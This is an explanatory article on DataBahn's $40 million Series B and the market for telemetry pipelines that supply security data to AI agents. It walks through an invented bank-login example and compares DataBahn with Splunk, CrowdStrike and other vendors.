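# DataBahn's $40 million funding round and the market for supplying company data to AI agents

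## The funding round, the company and the basic terms

DataBahn is a software company in Dallas, Texas. Its product collects the activity records that a business's computers, networks and applications produce, trims and reshapes them, and sends them to the systems that use them. Until recently those systems were mostly security tools and databases. DataBahn now expects AI agents (language models that work towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as searches) to become heavy users of the same records, and has raised money on that expectation.

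On 30 July 2026, DataBahn (2026) announced that it had closed a $40 million Series B, the venture capital round that usually follows seed funding and a Series A. Insight Partners, a New York software investor with over $90 billion in regulatory assets under management, led the round. Existing investors Forgepoint Capital, GTM Capital and S3 Ventures also invested more. DataBahn plans to spend the money on research and new product features, and to sell to mid-sized companies as well as the large global ones it started with. On 3 August, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the law firm that represented DataBahn, confirmed that the round had closed.

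DataBahn puts its total funding at $59 million. In June 2025, DataBahn (2025) announced a $17 million Series A led by Forgepoint and put its total funding at $19 million, which leaves about $2 million from before that round. The company has not itemized that earlier funding, but according to Blocks and Files' *Databahn thinks your SIEM data is mostly wasted*, the seed funding came from GTM Capital. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) dated the first closing of the Series A to 25 April 2025, so DataBahn may have had fifteen months between the Series A and the $40 million round, rather than the thirteen between the press releases.

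DataBahn did not disclose a valuation, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the company the $40 million bought. It also gave no revenue figure or number of customers, as Dallas Innovates' *DataBahn Raises $40M Series B Led by Insight Partners* pointed out. It published growth rates, but without a starting figure these could describe a tiny business or a substantial one. The nearest comparison is Cribl, which DataBahn's president named as its biggest rival in Axios' *Data startup DataBahn raises $17M Series A* (2025). Cribl was valued at $3.5 billion in August 2024.

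### Founders and history

Nanda Santhana, the chief executive, and Nithya Nareshkumar, the president, founded the company. Santhana has spent most of his career in security software. Blocks and Files reports that he worked at Vaau, which Sun Microsystems bought in 2008 to strengthen its identity-management products, then at Sun, Oracle and Securonix, where he was a founding member and stayed for almost twelve years. Securonix sells software that uses machine learning to look for attacks in large volumes of security records. Nareshkumar worked on the customer side, first for thirteen years at JP Morgan and then as a managing director at the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which clears and settles trades for US securities markets.

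In *Databahn.ai*, a Pulse 2.0 interview after the Series A, Nareshkumar dated the idea to 2022, when she saw companies caught in a "hairy ball of data pipelines" that moved redundant data around and raised costs. The founders proposed to separate the collection of security records from the products that store and search them. The choice is notable because one of them had helped to build such a product, and customers that control their own collection can send less data to any one vendor and leave that vendor more easily.

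Published accounts disagree about when DataBahn was founded. SiliconANGLE's *DataBahn raises $40M as AI agents queue up for enterprise telemetry* (2026) gives 2024, and Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ DataBahn.ai Raises $17M Series A ‘To Redefine Enterprise Data Pipelines’* gives July 2024. The evidence for 2023 is better. Nareshkumar told Pulse 2.0 that she co-founded the company that year, and Blocks and Files gives July 2023. According to The Org's *Mihir M. Nair*, a profile of DataBahn's head of architecture, he left Securonix in June 2023 and started at DataBahn that September. In June 2025, DataBahn described what its platform had achieved "in under two years", which fits a founding in July 2023 better than one eleven months earlier. Dallas Innovates and Blocks and Files both give July, so the 2024 date may have the wrong year.

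DataBahn gives Dallas as its headquarters, as do Axios and Blocks and Files. Dallas Innovates first ran its report of the Series B under the headline *Plano’s DataBahn Raises $40M Series B Led by Insight Partners*, referring to a city just north of Dallas, but later changed both the headline and the text to Dallas.

DataBahn's product began with security records and records from industrial and other connected devices. SiliconANGLE's *DataBahn raises $17M to automate data pipeline management with AI agents* (2025) reports that it had since expanded to records from business applications and IT infrastructure. In June 2025 DataBahn said it would spend its new money on AI agents that help run the pipeline by automating data engineering. In July 2026 it emphasized agents that need the pipeline's data. The change was less abrupt than the two announcements make it look, because DataBahn (2025) had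 already launched Reef, which prepares security records for use by AI tools, in April 2025, and the Series A announcement described the platform as a "unified control plane for enterprise data".

As of early December 2026, the latest significant company news was the launch of Federated Search and Orchestration at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 4 August, five days after the funding announcement (DataBahn, 2026). Security teams and their AI agents can use it to search records where they are already stored, and an agent can return a finished investigation with citations. DataBahn was advertising "federated search capabilities" as early as the Series A, so the launch looks more like an extension of an existing feature than a new line of business.

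### One failed login at a bank

An invented example shows what this software does. At 2:14 on a Tuesday morning, somebody enters the wrong password for a bank payments clerk's account. The login server rejects the attempt and writes a log entry, which is a few lines of text with the time, the account name, the IP address (the network address the attempt came from) and a code for the reason it failed.

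That entry is a piece of *telemetry*, the name for the records that computers, networks and applications produce about their own activity. Logs describe single events. Metrics are measurements taken at intervals, such as logins per minute, and traces follow one request through every program that handles it. A large bank's servers record failed logins all day long because people mistype their passwords. Nearly all of these entries are worthless, but occasionally one is the first sign of a break-in, and an analyst cannot tell which from the entry alone.

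From the login server the entry goes into a *telemetry pipeline*, software that sits between the systems that produce telemetry and the systems that use it. In a blog post that DataBahn quoted in 2025, the research firm Forrester listed what such tools can do with data: "route, reduce, redact, enrich or transform" it. For the clerk's login, the work might go like this:

- **Normalization.** The pipeline rewrites the entry into a common set of field names and formats. A Windows server records the account name in a field with the label "TargetUserName", while other products have their own labels for the same fact. Once every product's entries use one label, a single search finds them all.
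- **Enrichment.** The pipeline adds facts that the server did not have. It looks up the IP address in the bank's inventory and notes that it belongs to a laptop on loan to an outside contractor.
- **Reduction.** It removes fields that nobody uses and merges exact repeats. It may also redact, or mask, personal details.
- **Routing.** It sends a short version of the entry to one system and the full original to another.

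The short version goes to the bank's *SIEM* (security information and event management) system. A SIEM stores and searches security records, and it alerts security staff when records match a rule, such as twenty failed logins on one account within five minutes followed by a successful one. SIEM vendors often charge by the volume of data they take in, so the bank can lower its bill by using a pipeline to remove fields and duplicates before the data reaches the SIEM.

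The full original goes to a *data lake*, cheap storage that holds large volumes of data in open formats until somebody needs to search it. The bank may have to keep login records for years to satisfy auditors, and a lake costs far less for that purpose than a SIEM. But companies that moved telemetry into cheaper storage to control SIEM costs now have security data scattered across lakes, cloud storage, archives and analytics systems, according to TFiR's *DataBahn Launches Federated Search and Orchestration for AI-Powered Security Operations*. An investigator who wants the clerk's last ninety days of logins may have to look in several of them. *Federated search* is meant to solve this by running one query across several stores without first copying their data to one place.

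Suppose the nineteen further failures and the success follow, and the SIEM raises its alert. The bank has an AI agent investigate the alert instead of waiting for an analyst to wake up. The agent might search the SIEM for other attempts from the same laptop, then search the lake for the clerk's usual working hours, then check the staff directory to see whether the clerk is on leave. It chooses each step based on what the previous one returned, then writes a report or, if the bank allows it, locks the account.

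To do any of this, the agent needs access to each system. Many agents now use the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data sources. A program called an MCP server sits between the agent and the SIEM and gives the agent a list of available operations, such as "search logs", and the inputs each requires. The agent sends a request in the standard format, and the server runs the search and returns the result as text. With a common standard, the bank does not have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and system. DataBahn built Reef on its own MCP server.

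An agent's *context* is everything it has in front of it when it takes a step (the instruction, the alert, the list of tools, the search results so far). The model has only this and what it learned in training to work with. Context has a size limit and a price, which vendors measure in *tokens*, units of text that are often a few characters long. If one raw login entry takes up 400 tokens, ten thousand entries take up four million, and the bank pays for them each time the model processes them. The list of tools also uses tokens. In *Architecting the Data Layer for AI Agents*, Nardon describes how TOTVS, a Brazilian maker of business software, selects MCP tools dynamically to limit that overhead.

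So a person or a program has to choose what goes into the context, and the choice affects the result. Given only the 2:14 entry, the agent could reasonably conclude that the clerk had mistyped a password. If the context also includes records of the contractor's laptop and the clerk's leave, the same entry suggests that someone stole the password. Ten thousand unsorted entries might also contain the answer, but they would cost much more to process, and the model would be more likely to miss it. A bank may also not want to let a security agent read staff records at all.

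### The bet and the two rival positions

DataBahn calls software that makes this choice an *agentic data control plane*, a layer that reduces, enriches, governs and routes data for both ordinary applications and AI agents. The term comes from networking, where the control plane decides where traffic should go and the data plane carries it.

DataBahn is betting that companies will buy a separate layer of software to decide which data their AI agents receive, rather than leave that decision to the products that already store their data. Its main argument for a separate layer is neutrality, meaning that the layer is not tied to any one storage product, security vendor or AI model. At the bank, an independent pipeline would prepare the login record once and supply it to whichever SIEM, lake or agent the bank used that year. The Next Web's *The unsexy layer AI agents actually need* expressed interest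 but said DataBahn still has to prove its label describes "a real, separate layer".

Vendors of security platforms would rather make the pipeline a feature of what they already sell. Splunk, a SIEM maker owned by the networking company Cisco, describes a case very close to the bank's in *From Vision to Value*. Suspicious activity appears in the logins of a privileged account, an analyst draws on a Splunk-managed data lake and on federated search across outside stores, and the alert can start an AI agent with the relevant context already attached. A customer that buys all of this from Splunk has a less obvious need for DataBahn but becomes more dependent on Splunk.

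A third group starts from the data platform, the large general-purpose system where a company keeps its business data, often a Databricks or Snowflake product. Bain & Company's *Databricks Data + AI Summit* (2026) reports that Databricks now presents its platform as more than a place to store, query and govern data. In the headline, Bain calls it "the Agentic Enterprise Control Plane", and DataBahn described itself in nearly the same words five weeks later. If the bank took this route, it would keep the login record alongside its payment and staff records, and it could extend its existing employee permissions for that data to the agent.

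## DataBahn's case for an independent layer, and how its product works

Nanda Santhana's argument starts with AI agents now using telemetry. When DataBahn announced its Series B, it argued that agents cannot reason or act well without "trusted, contextualized data". Santhana said that "AI is only as good as the enterprise data it can understand."

Giving each new user of data a copy of everything is the simplest approach, but it adds costs. Cloud providers charge for moving data, storage costs money, and a model's owner charges for every token the model processes. SiliconANGLE pointed out that all of these bills grow with volume. Santhana concludes that companies should stop building systems to move more data and work on getting "the right data at the right time" to each application and agent.

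He wants software to make that choice in transit, before the data reaches any store. Filtering a record after a SIEM has taken it in does not recover the charge for it. He also wants a neutral party to make the choice. In TFiR's *How DataBahn's $17M Series A is Solving the Enterprise "Hairy Ball of Data Engineering"*, co-founder Nithya Nareshkumar complained that companies using a traditional SIEM are "renting access to your own telemetry", because they pay another company to store and search records their own machines produced.

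Max Wolff, a managing director at Insight Partners, made a similar case. He expects the next generation of infrastructure to depend less on "where data is stored" than on how well software can orchestrate it for AI. If he is right, Databricks and Snowflake have less of an advantage from already holding a company's data. Santhana sells the product and Wolff's firm has just invested in DataBahn, so both have a financial interest in this argument.

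Most of this is plausible, but cost savings alone don't justify a neutral party. A SIEM vendor that owned a pipeline could filter records at the same point and save its customer the same money. It might not, because a vendor that charges by volume earns more when more data gets through. That is a decent argument for an independent layer, though it gets weaker wherever SIEM vendors stop charging by volume.

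It is also hard to choose records in transit, because nobody knows which ones an investigator will want even minutes later. DataBahn's software addresses this by forwarding only what live operations need and retrieving further context when somebody asks for it. The pipeline has handled forwarding since the company's early days, and most of what DataBahn launched in August 2026 concerns retrieval.

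### One record through the pipeline

The clerk's failed login enters DataBahn through Smart Edge, the collection software. Taylor and Aghaizu of the research firm Software Analyst Cyber Research described how it works in *The Rise of Security Data Pipeline Platforms* (November 2025). They relied on product demonstrations, customer interviews, and a detailed questionnaire whose answers they checked against screenshots. Their account is therefore more dependable than marketing copy, but they did not measure performance.

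Smart Edge can collect records in several ways. The bank can install it on the login server or set it to query a cloud service on a schedule. It can receive records that another system pushes out, or read them from a streaming system such as Kafka, which large companies use to pass data between programs. It can also collect from a machine without installing anything there, which DataBahn (2025) calls the "phantom collector". The installed version is a small program that the industry calls an "agent", a much older use of the word, unrelated to AI.

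Collection is important to DataBahn's argument because many security and monitoring products come with their own collectors. One server may run several of them, and a company that changes its SIEM may have to replace a collector on thousands of machines. In August 2025 DataBahn launched a single endpoint agent to replace these overlapping collectors and feed any tool. APMdigest lists it as part of Smart Edge. A bank that adopts it can change SIEMs without touching the login server. But the bank would then depend on DataBahn's collector and have to replace it if it left DataBahn.

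The entry goes from Smart Edge to Highway, the processing engine. Highway first parses it, splitting the text into separate fields, and then normalizes the fields, often to OCSF (the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework), an open set of field names for security records. It can also produce vendors' preferred formats, including Splunk's CIM, Google's UDM and Microsoft's ASIM. After normalizing the fields, Highway adds facts from other sources and removes what the destination does not need.

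The table gives an invented, simplified example of what might happen to the clerk's login. It uses field names from Windows and OCSF and the kinds of changes that Taylor and Aghaizu list as typical of these products.

| Fact | Raw entry from the Windows server | Version sent to the SIEM |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | `EventID: 4625` | `class_name: Authentication`, `activity_name: Logon` |
| Result | `Status: 0xC000006D`, `SubStatus: 0xC000006A` | `status: Failure`, `status_detail: wrong password` |
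| Account | `TargetUserName: jmorris` | `user.name: jmorris` |
| Source address | `IpAddress: 10.20.4.17` | `src_endpoint.ip: 10.20.4.17` |
| Owner of the device | Absent | Laptop on loan to an outside contractor |
| Role of the account holder | Absent | Payments department, can approve transfers |
| Match with known attackers' addresses | Absent | None |
| Remaining content | Process numbers, encryption key length, empty fields, several paragraphs of standard explanation | Removed |

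The raw entry is longer and less useful. Windows attaches the same explanatory text to every failed login, so a large bank that sends it to a SIEM pays to store that text each time. The shorter version also has three facts that the server could not have supplied.

Before removing anything, the software runs checks that DataBahn calls governance. Nareshkumar and Aditya Sundararam, the chief product officer, described them in TFiR's *AI-Ready Security Data Pipelines Cut SIEM Costs 60%*. The software looks for damaged or incomplete records, sensitive details that should not reach an outside system, and sources that have stopped sending. The last check matters because the SIEM raises no alerts about a login server that has stopped sending records, so the server can look safe. The security staff Taylor and Aghaizu interviewed worried more about missing records than about having too many.

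Finally, Highway routes the records to the SIEM and the data lake, and it can also send a selected stream to an AI system. Nareshkumar estimated in 2025 that 20 to 30 percent of a typical company's telemetry is relevant enough to security to belong in the SIEM. As records pass through, DataBahn also builds what it calls micro-indexes, lightweight guides to their contents that make later searches of the raw data faster.

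### The console, the engine and Cruz

The bank's engineers use a console to connect sources, write rules and decide where data should go. A separate pipeline engine carries out those instructions and handles the bank's records. DataBahn can host both parts, or the bank can run the engine in its own cloud account or data center while DataBahn hosts the console. A customer with strict requirements can run everything on its own premises.

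The middle arrangement is probably the most interesting for a bank, because an outside company runs the management software while the engine processes the login records on machines the bank controls. The engine spreads its work over several machines, one of which coordinates the others. If a destination such as the SIEM stops responding, the engine queues the records or sends them by another route, so that an outage does not leave a gap in the evidence.

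Engineers would call the console the control plane and the engine the data plane. DataBahn uses "agentic data control plane" to mean the whole product, which also includes the search and investigation tools.

Pipelines need constant maintenance, and Cruz, DataBahn's AI assistant, does part of that work. For example, a software update might rename the field that holds the account name, which is a case of what engineers call schema drift. A parser written for the old name would then produce records with no account, and the SIEM's rule about twenty failures on one account would stop working without any error message. Cruz can detect the change and write a new parser. It can also suggest what to filter out, convert records from one vendor's format to another's, and recommend cheaper storage for data that analysts seldom search.

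Accounts differ on how much Cruz does on its own. In the 2025 interview with TFiR, Nareshkumar called it a "data-engineer-in-a-box", and TFiR reported that Cruz often takes corrective action without anyone stepping in. But that November, Taylor and Aghaizu reported that Cruz worked under human approval and review, kept a record of every change, and remained "predictive and guided, not autonomous". Their account is better evidence of how large customers were using Cruz, because they had seen the product and spoken to some of those customers.

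In March 2026 DataBahn offered more autonomy with Agent Farm, a group of six specialized AI agents described in Help Net Security's *DataBahn brings AI-driven intelligence into the security pipeline*. One agent builds connectors to new sources, and another keeps an inventory of devices based on their telemetry. The other four check that data is fresh, confirm that it has arrived, protect sensitive fields and look for kinds of attack that the bank's current data could not reveal.

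Customers can buy these capabilities at three levels. Foundation, the basic level, is a pipeline with monitoring and built-in data engineering. With AI Assist, agents point out problems but do not act on them. With AI Autonomy, agents make the changes themselves, including repairs to broken pipelines. Many of the security leaders Taylor and Aghaizu interviewed welcomed AI for repetitive work such as writing parsers but were not ready to let it make decisions, so AI Assist seems closest to what they wanted. With AI Autonomy, an agent's mistake could change what the bank records before a person has reviewed the change.

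### A question from an investigator

The steps described so far happen as data arrives, while Federated Search and Orchestration, which DataBahn (2026) launched at Black Hat, is for questions that come up later.

Suppose the bank's analyst sees the alert and asks in plain English, "What else has this laptop done in the past ninety days?" The recent logins are in the SIEM, the older ones are in the lake, and the building's door-reader records are in a storage account that nobody connected to the security tools. Without federated search, the analyst has to know about all three places and write a separate query for each, often in a different query language.

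DataBahn's search queries all three at once. The launch extended it to raw storage that the customer has never brought into the pipeline, so it can be used on the door records in the example, which never passed through Highway. DataBahn advertises the feature as needing "no central index", but it also says a separate Indicator Index finds signs of a known attack, such as a malicious IP address, in seconds. The fastest searches therefore probably rely on some advance preparation, and searches of old files that no pipeline has processed are likely to be slower.

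The results then pass through Reef, which DataBahn now describes as a live knowledge graph, meaning a store of things and the relationships between them. For example, it can record that an IP address belongs to a laptop, that a contractor has the laptop, and that the laptop can reach the payments system. Reef can then use an IP address to identify the device, its owner and its "blast radius", meaning the systems an attacker could damage from there. The analyst or AI agent gets this information with the search result, without having to look it up.

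Office networks often give the same IP address to different devices on different days, so a graph that held only today's assignments could name the wrong owner for a login from two months ago. Enrichment in transit avoids this problem because Highway attaches the owner's name when the record is made. For door records and other data that never went through Highway, a buyer would want to know whether Reef keeps a history of past assignments.

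The analyst can also hand over the entire investigation to Lumen, DataBahn's agent for threat hunting and forensics. Threat hunting means searching for intruders whom no alert has caught, and forensics means reconstructing what happened after an attack. Lumen runs the searches, connects the results and returns a timeline with a citation for each event. For the clerk's account, an invented timeline might read:

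- 1:52, the contractor's badge opens a side door (door records, storage account)
- 2:14, first failed login from the contractor's laptop (SIEM)
- 2:14 to 2:17, nineteen more failures (SIEM)
- 2:18, successful login to the clerk's account (SIEM)
- 2:23, the account opens the page for approving transfers (application log, data lake)

The citations let the analyst open each record and confirm that the event took place, which a summary without sources would not allow. They are less useful for catching omissions. If the search failed to reach one of the stores, the timeline could give a wrong account of what happened even if every line were correct. DataBahn gave no error rate for Lumen when it announced the release.

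The bank's own AI agents can also use MCP Hub to reach the stores that Lumen uses. MCP Hub is a gateway that applies permissions and logs what each agent does.

### What existed before August 2026

DataBahn has kept several product names while changing the products, which makes it hard to tell what it has added for AI agents. Intellyx's *DataBahn* (July 2025), an analyst brief, already listed four products that worked together: Smart Edge, Highway, Cruz and Reef. Reef was a chatbot in that brief, but DataBahn had first launched it as a searchable layer of metadata, promising that searches that had taken 5 to 60 minutes would take seconds.

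Sources also differ on which part of DataBahn's product performs federated search. In June 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed it to a group of AI agents called Phantom, a name DataBahn used two months later for its collector. By November, Taylor and Aghaizu were attributing it to Reef.

| Part of the product | By the end of 2025 | After the August 2026 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Edge and Highway | Collected, normalized, enriched, reduced and routed records | The same work, which also supplies the new search tools |
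| Cruz | Wrote parsers, fixed schema drift and suggested filters, subject to human approval | No change announced at the launch |
| Federated search | Available through Reef | Also covers raw storage outside the pipeline |
| Reef | Chatbot and searchable metadata, with an MCP server | Knowledge graph that adds device, owner and blast radius to search results |
| Lumen | Absent from Intellyx's list and from Taylor and Aghaizu's account | Runs an investigation and returns a cited timeline |
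| Access for outside AI agents | MCP server built for Reef | MCP Hub, a gateway to many systems |

Lumen is the clearest break with the earlier product because it interprets data, while Smart Edge, Highway and Cruz prepare data for somebody else to interpret. Lumen may be a little older than the launch, since TFiR reported that the release "expands" it.

Santhana described the change of direction in a video that Dallas Innovates quoted, saying that DataBahn was originally "all about moving the right data to the right destination" and that AI was changing the landscape. The pipeline remains the foundation, though, and a company could still buy DataBahn to cut its SIEM bill without connecting an AI agent to it.

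### Whether DataBahn is still neutral

Neutrality was DataBahn's main reason for existing as a separate company, and much of its claim to be neutral holds up. Highway can send the same records to competing SIEMs in the format each one requires, and customers can keep the full originals in a data lake they own. DataBahn told TFiR that customers had moved close to 1,000 data feeds between platforms without long periods of paying for both. According to Taylor and Aghaizu, DataBahn charges by the volume of data it takes in, so it earns nothing extra by sending a record to Microsoft instead of Splunk.

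DataBahn does have commercial ties. It sells through Microsoft's marketplace, where purchases can count towards a customer's existing spending commitment to Microsoft, and it has promoted an expanded partnership around Microsoft Sentinel, a SIEM. But it has also partnered with Exabeam, a competing SIEM vendor, and is available on Amazon's marketplace. It offers its own storage, which customers don't have to use. These partnerships are compatible with neutrality as long as no partner gets better treatment, and there is no public evidence that one does.

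A customer can also become dependent on an independent vendor such as DataBahn. After a few years, a bank's collectors, parsers, routing rules and knowledge graph might all be in DataBahn's product. Replacing it would then be a large project, even though the bank could easily change its SIEM. Open formats reduce the problem because the bank could still read its stored records, but it would have to rebuild the rest.

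Another problem is that Lumen, DataBahn's threat-hunting agent, departs from a strategy that Taylor and Aghaizu had praised. In November 2025 they listed among the company's strengths that it was building an independent layer "without targeting SIEM adjacent analytical / threat detection features", which they thought let it concentrate on the pipeline. DataBahn launched Lumen nine months later and quoted their report in the announcement to support the product.

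The change had begun by March 2026, when DataBahn said that its pipelines could now "detect, decide and act on data as it flows". Its partnerships still separated the pipeline from detection and investigation. Exabeam describes a joint product in which DataBahn collects, filters and routes the data and Exabeam handles the rest. In another announcement of the partnership, Exabeam said that DataBahn filters out "the junk" and Exabeam enriches what remains. Nareshkumar made the same distinction when she praised Sentinel's "analytics and investigation capabilities" and presented DataBahn as the pipeline in front of them.

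Lumen starts work when somebody asks it to investigate, so it does not make DataBahn a SIEM vendor. The bank would still need something else to raise the alert at 2:18 in the morning. A company could keep Sentinel for alerts and use Lumen to look into them.

But SIEM vendors are adding their own AI agents for investigation. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that continuously investigates incidents in Microsoft Defender, a family of security products. The agent combines alerts, events and users' behavior into a single timeline and looks for missing parts of the attack. Datadog, whose monitoring platform is another possible destination for telemetry, sells a threat-hunting agent that forms a theory about an attacker and tests it against logs, network traffic and login records. Both agents overlap heavily with Lumen.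 A bank that already pays Microsoft for an investigating agent has little reason to pay DataBahn for a second one, unless Lumen can find evidence that Microsoft's agent cannot reach.

So DataBahn now competes with the tools it feeds, in investigation but not in alerting. Its search feature adds to the competition, because if analysts can query every store from DataBahn's screen, they will spend less time in the SIEM and the bank will have less reason to keep data there. Nareshkumar argued for something like this in 2025, when she said SIEMs should do "less ingestion and more detection". SIEM vendors could reasonably read that as a plan to shrink their business, and DataBahn needs their cooperation to search their systems.

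DataBahn replies that its design keeps it independent. At the August launch, the company promised "any source, any destination, any model, with customer-owned keys", and said the product would keep working when a customer replaced a tool underneath it. It did not say what the keys are for. They could be encryption keys, which would let customers cut off DataBahn's access to their data, or keys to an account with an AI company, which would mean customers choose and pay for the model. Either would give customers some control.

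This largely answers the fear of lock-in, because a bank could move from Sentinel to Splunk, or from one AI model to another, and keep using DataBahn. It is less convincing on the conflict of interest, because DataBahn now earns money when customers choose Lumen and also controls the context that a competing agent may want to use. DataBahn could give Lumen a richer version of Reef's graph or faster searches while still supporting every source, destination and model.

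DataBahn has gone some way towards ruling that out by promising that customers' own agents will get "the same access your analysts have". The bank could test this fairly easily by giving the clerk's case to both Lumen and an outside agent connected through MCP Hub, then comparing the records and Reef context each receives. If they match, Lumen is one more product on an open layer, and the bank loses nothing by ignoring it. If Lumen gets more, DataBahn has started to do what it accuses SIEM vendors of doing.

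Buyers who prefer a pipeline company that doesn't also sell an analysis product have fewer choices than they did in 2025. Cribl, DataBahn's largest independent competitor, launched its own SIEM in September 2026, according to The Datatech Times' *Cribl enters SIEM market and launches AI gateway StreamAI* (2026). Taylor and Aghaizu had warned that pipeline companies that try to own every layer risk becoming "another feature in someone else's platform". DataBahn has also expanded beyond pipelines, though not as far as Cribl.

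## The case for building the pipeline into security platforms

Security and monitoring companies bought five businesses with telemetry pipelines between August 2025 and April 2026. Splunk and its parent, Cisco, offer a similar set of products under their own names. All of these vendors argue, with good reason, that customers should get the pipeline from the company that also searches the data and looks for threats.

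A detection rule only works if the fields it checks are still in the record. The bank's pipeline removed the encryption key length from the clerk's failed login because the field looked useless. But in successful logins, some published rules check for a key length of zero, along with other signs, to catch an attacker using a stolen password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows sometimes accepts in its place. If the bank removed the field from those records too, these rules would stop matching, and the SIEM would report no error.

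A SIEM vendor writes many of its customers' rules and knows which fields those rules need. An independent pipeline vendor has to work this out for every SIEM it supplies, and check again whenever the rules change.

CrowdStrike, which sells a SIEM as well as software that protects individual computers, strictly limits how customers can change data on its way into the SIEM. They can use its pipeline, Falcon Onum, to mask personal details or send some records elsewhere, but they can't change the structure that CrowdStrike's detections rely on. They have much more freedom to filter and reshape data going to another company's product. CrowdStrike also plans to offer "Certified Pipelines", which would check that a change keeps the fields that detections, searches and AI agents need.

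One product is also simpler to run. If the clerk's logins stop reaching the SIEM, a bank with a separate pipeline may have two vendors blaming each other. When Palo Alto Networks completed its own pipeline purchase, its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, said that companies want "fewer vendors, deeper partnerships" (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). That view is expected from someone who sells a very broad platform, but it is reasonable, because coordinating two support teams during an outage is difficult.

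A separate pipeline is one more thing that can break. In CrowdStrike's managed service, where its staff monitor customers' systems, the software on each computer sends data straight to CrowdStrike, and Onum handles only copies. But a pipeline can fail no matter who owns it, and a company that buys everything from one vendor suffers more when that vendor makes a mistake. A faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 crashed millions of Windows computers.

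### Splunk and the "middleware tax"

Splunk's main objection to standalone pipelines is cost. Pimpalkhare argues in *The Great Telemetry Debate*, an article for Splunk, that companies using them pay twice, once to process and move their data and again to store and analyze it. He calls this the "middleware tax" (middleware is software that sits between other programs).

Companies that buy a separate pipeline do pay twice, but they can still spend less overall. Suppose the pipeline costs *p* for each gigabyte that enters it, the SIEM costs *s* for each gigabyte it takes in, and the pipeline removes a fraction *r* of the data. For each original gigabyte, the company pays *s* without the pipeline and *p* + (1 − *r*)*s* with it, so the pipeline saves money whenever *rs* is greater than *p*. If the pipeline removes half the data, it saves money only if it costs less than half as much per gigabyte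 as the SIEM.

The tax is therefore a better argument against DataBahn than against pipelines in general. A SIEM vendor that included equally good filtering at no extra charge would save the bank all of *rs*. But the vendor could also quietly raise *s* to pay for the filtering, so the bank would need to compare total bills.

Pimpalkhare thinks the bigger problem is now the effect on AI. He compares a traditional pipeline to a customs checkpoint where staff must repack every shipment into the same container, so the line stops whenever the contents change. Data may then reach an AI agent late or without the context it needs. Splunk has the same problem because its own pipelines map records to its CIM format. It has added "Self-Healing Pipelines" that detect when records no longer fit and suggest repairs for an administrator to review. DataBahn's Cruz does much the same job.

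Splunk's alternative is Cisco Data Fabric, which Cisco launched in September 2025 with filtering near the source and searches across outside stores, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Cisco describes it as an architecture, and the Splunk platform does most of the work. For the clerk's login, it would go roughly like this:

- Edge Processor, which runs close to the login server, filters the entry, masks sensitive fields and decides where to send it. Ingest Processor can do similar work on Splunk's own machines.
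- Machine Data Lake keeps the full original. It doesn't have to index the entry first, meaning build the structures that make searches fast but add to the cost of a SIEM.
- Catalog lists the available sets of data and describes their contents, so that an investigator can find the older logins.
- Federated Search covers outside storage from Amazon and Microsoft as well as Databricks and Snowflake, according to Smart, in *No Data Left Behind*.

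This overlaps with most of what DataBahn sells. But the lake is very new. Splunk was still testing it with early customers in June 2026 and released it for general use before its conference that September. *Accelerating the Agentic Enterprise* (Lialias, 2026) reported that a global insurance company expected the lake to cut its spending by about 50 percent. That was the insurer's own forecast from the testing period, so it is weak evidence of what customers will save.

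Splunk lets customers make some choices, including which language model their agents use. But the bank's analysts would search in Splunk, and the more outside stores Splunk can search, the harder it would be to replace. Pimpalkhare himself writes that whoever controls the telemetry layer influences cost, governance and the quality of data for AI. That influence explains why Cisco wants to control the layer, and it also gives a bank reason to hesitate.

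### The purchases

CrowdStrike made the first large purchase, buying the startup Onum for $290 million. Its announcement (CrowdStrike, 2025) did not include the price, which comes from Garfinkle's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz on $290 million acquisition of startup Onum* (2025). SentinelOne, another maker of security software, followed with its own purchase twelve days later (SentinelOne, 2025) and gave the price in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors. The table's other entries come from Panther Labs' *Panther Acquires Datable to Accelerate its Complete AI SOC Platform* (2025), Palo Alto Networks (2025) and Dynatrace (2026).

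| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Price | Buyer's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | CrowdStrike | Onum | About $290 million | Move customers' data into its SIEM more easily and start detecting threats before the data arrives |
| 8 September 2025 | SentinelOne | Observo AI | About $225 million in cash and shares | Strengthen its SIEM, cut data costs and supply AI agents with better data |
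| 15 October 2025 | Panther Labs | Datable | Undisclosed | Speed up work on one platform that automates detection and response |
| 19 November 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Chronosphere | $3.35 billion | Enter observability and make it affordable to take in very large volumes of data |
| 8 April 2026 | Dynatrace | Bindplane | Undisclosed | Collect logs from more sources and give customers more control over telemetry |

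The price Palo Alto Networks paid for Chronosphere is weak evidence of a pipeline's value. Chronosphere is mainly an *observability* company, whose customers use telemetry to see how well their software is running and why it fails. It had more than $160 million in annual recurring revenue, so Palo Alto Networks paid up to 21 times that figure for a fast-growing business that included a pipeline. Forrester's *Paying To Observe It All* also found two motives for the deal, observability and AI, and described the pipeline as a way to feed XSIAM, Palo Alto Networks' security operations platform.

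Onum and Observo are better guides because a pipeline was their main product, but even their buyers paid for more than software. Nearly half of the shares in SentinelOne's offer for Observo have vesting conditions after the sale, which companies commonly use to keep founders and engineers from leaving.

CrowdStrike also wants customers' data to protect itself from competitors. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Garfinkle that "the more data we get in, the larger the moat", and he wants to use the data to improve CrowdStrike's AI. CrowdStrike therefore has more reason to make its pipeline very good at collecting data than to help customers send that data elsewhere.

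Cribl, which started with the pipeline, has also moved towards combining collection and detection. It bought CardinalOps, according to TechTarget's *Cribl buys CardinalOps for detection engineering, edges into SecOps*. When vendors from both sides of the market do this, it is harder to argue that the two functions belong in separate companies.

### The fear of renewed lock-in

Many companies bought an independent pipeline so they could change SIEMs without rebuilding everything. Security staff told Taylor and Aghaizu in 2025 that a new owner might favor its own products, support fewer destinations and make data harder to move. Some also expected new features to arrive more slowly once a large vendor set the priorities. One said, "we're just going to end up back where we started". Taylor and Aghaizu published these comments within three months of the Onum deal, so they are evidence of what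 customers feared but little evidence of what the new owners did.

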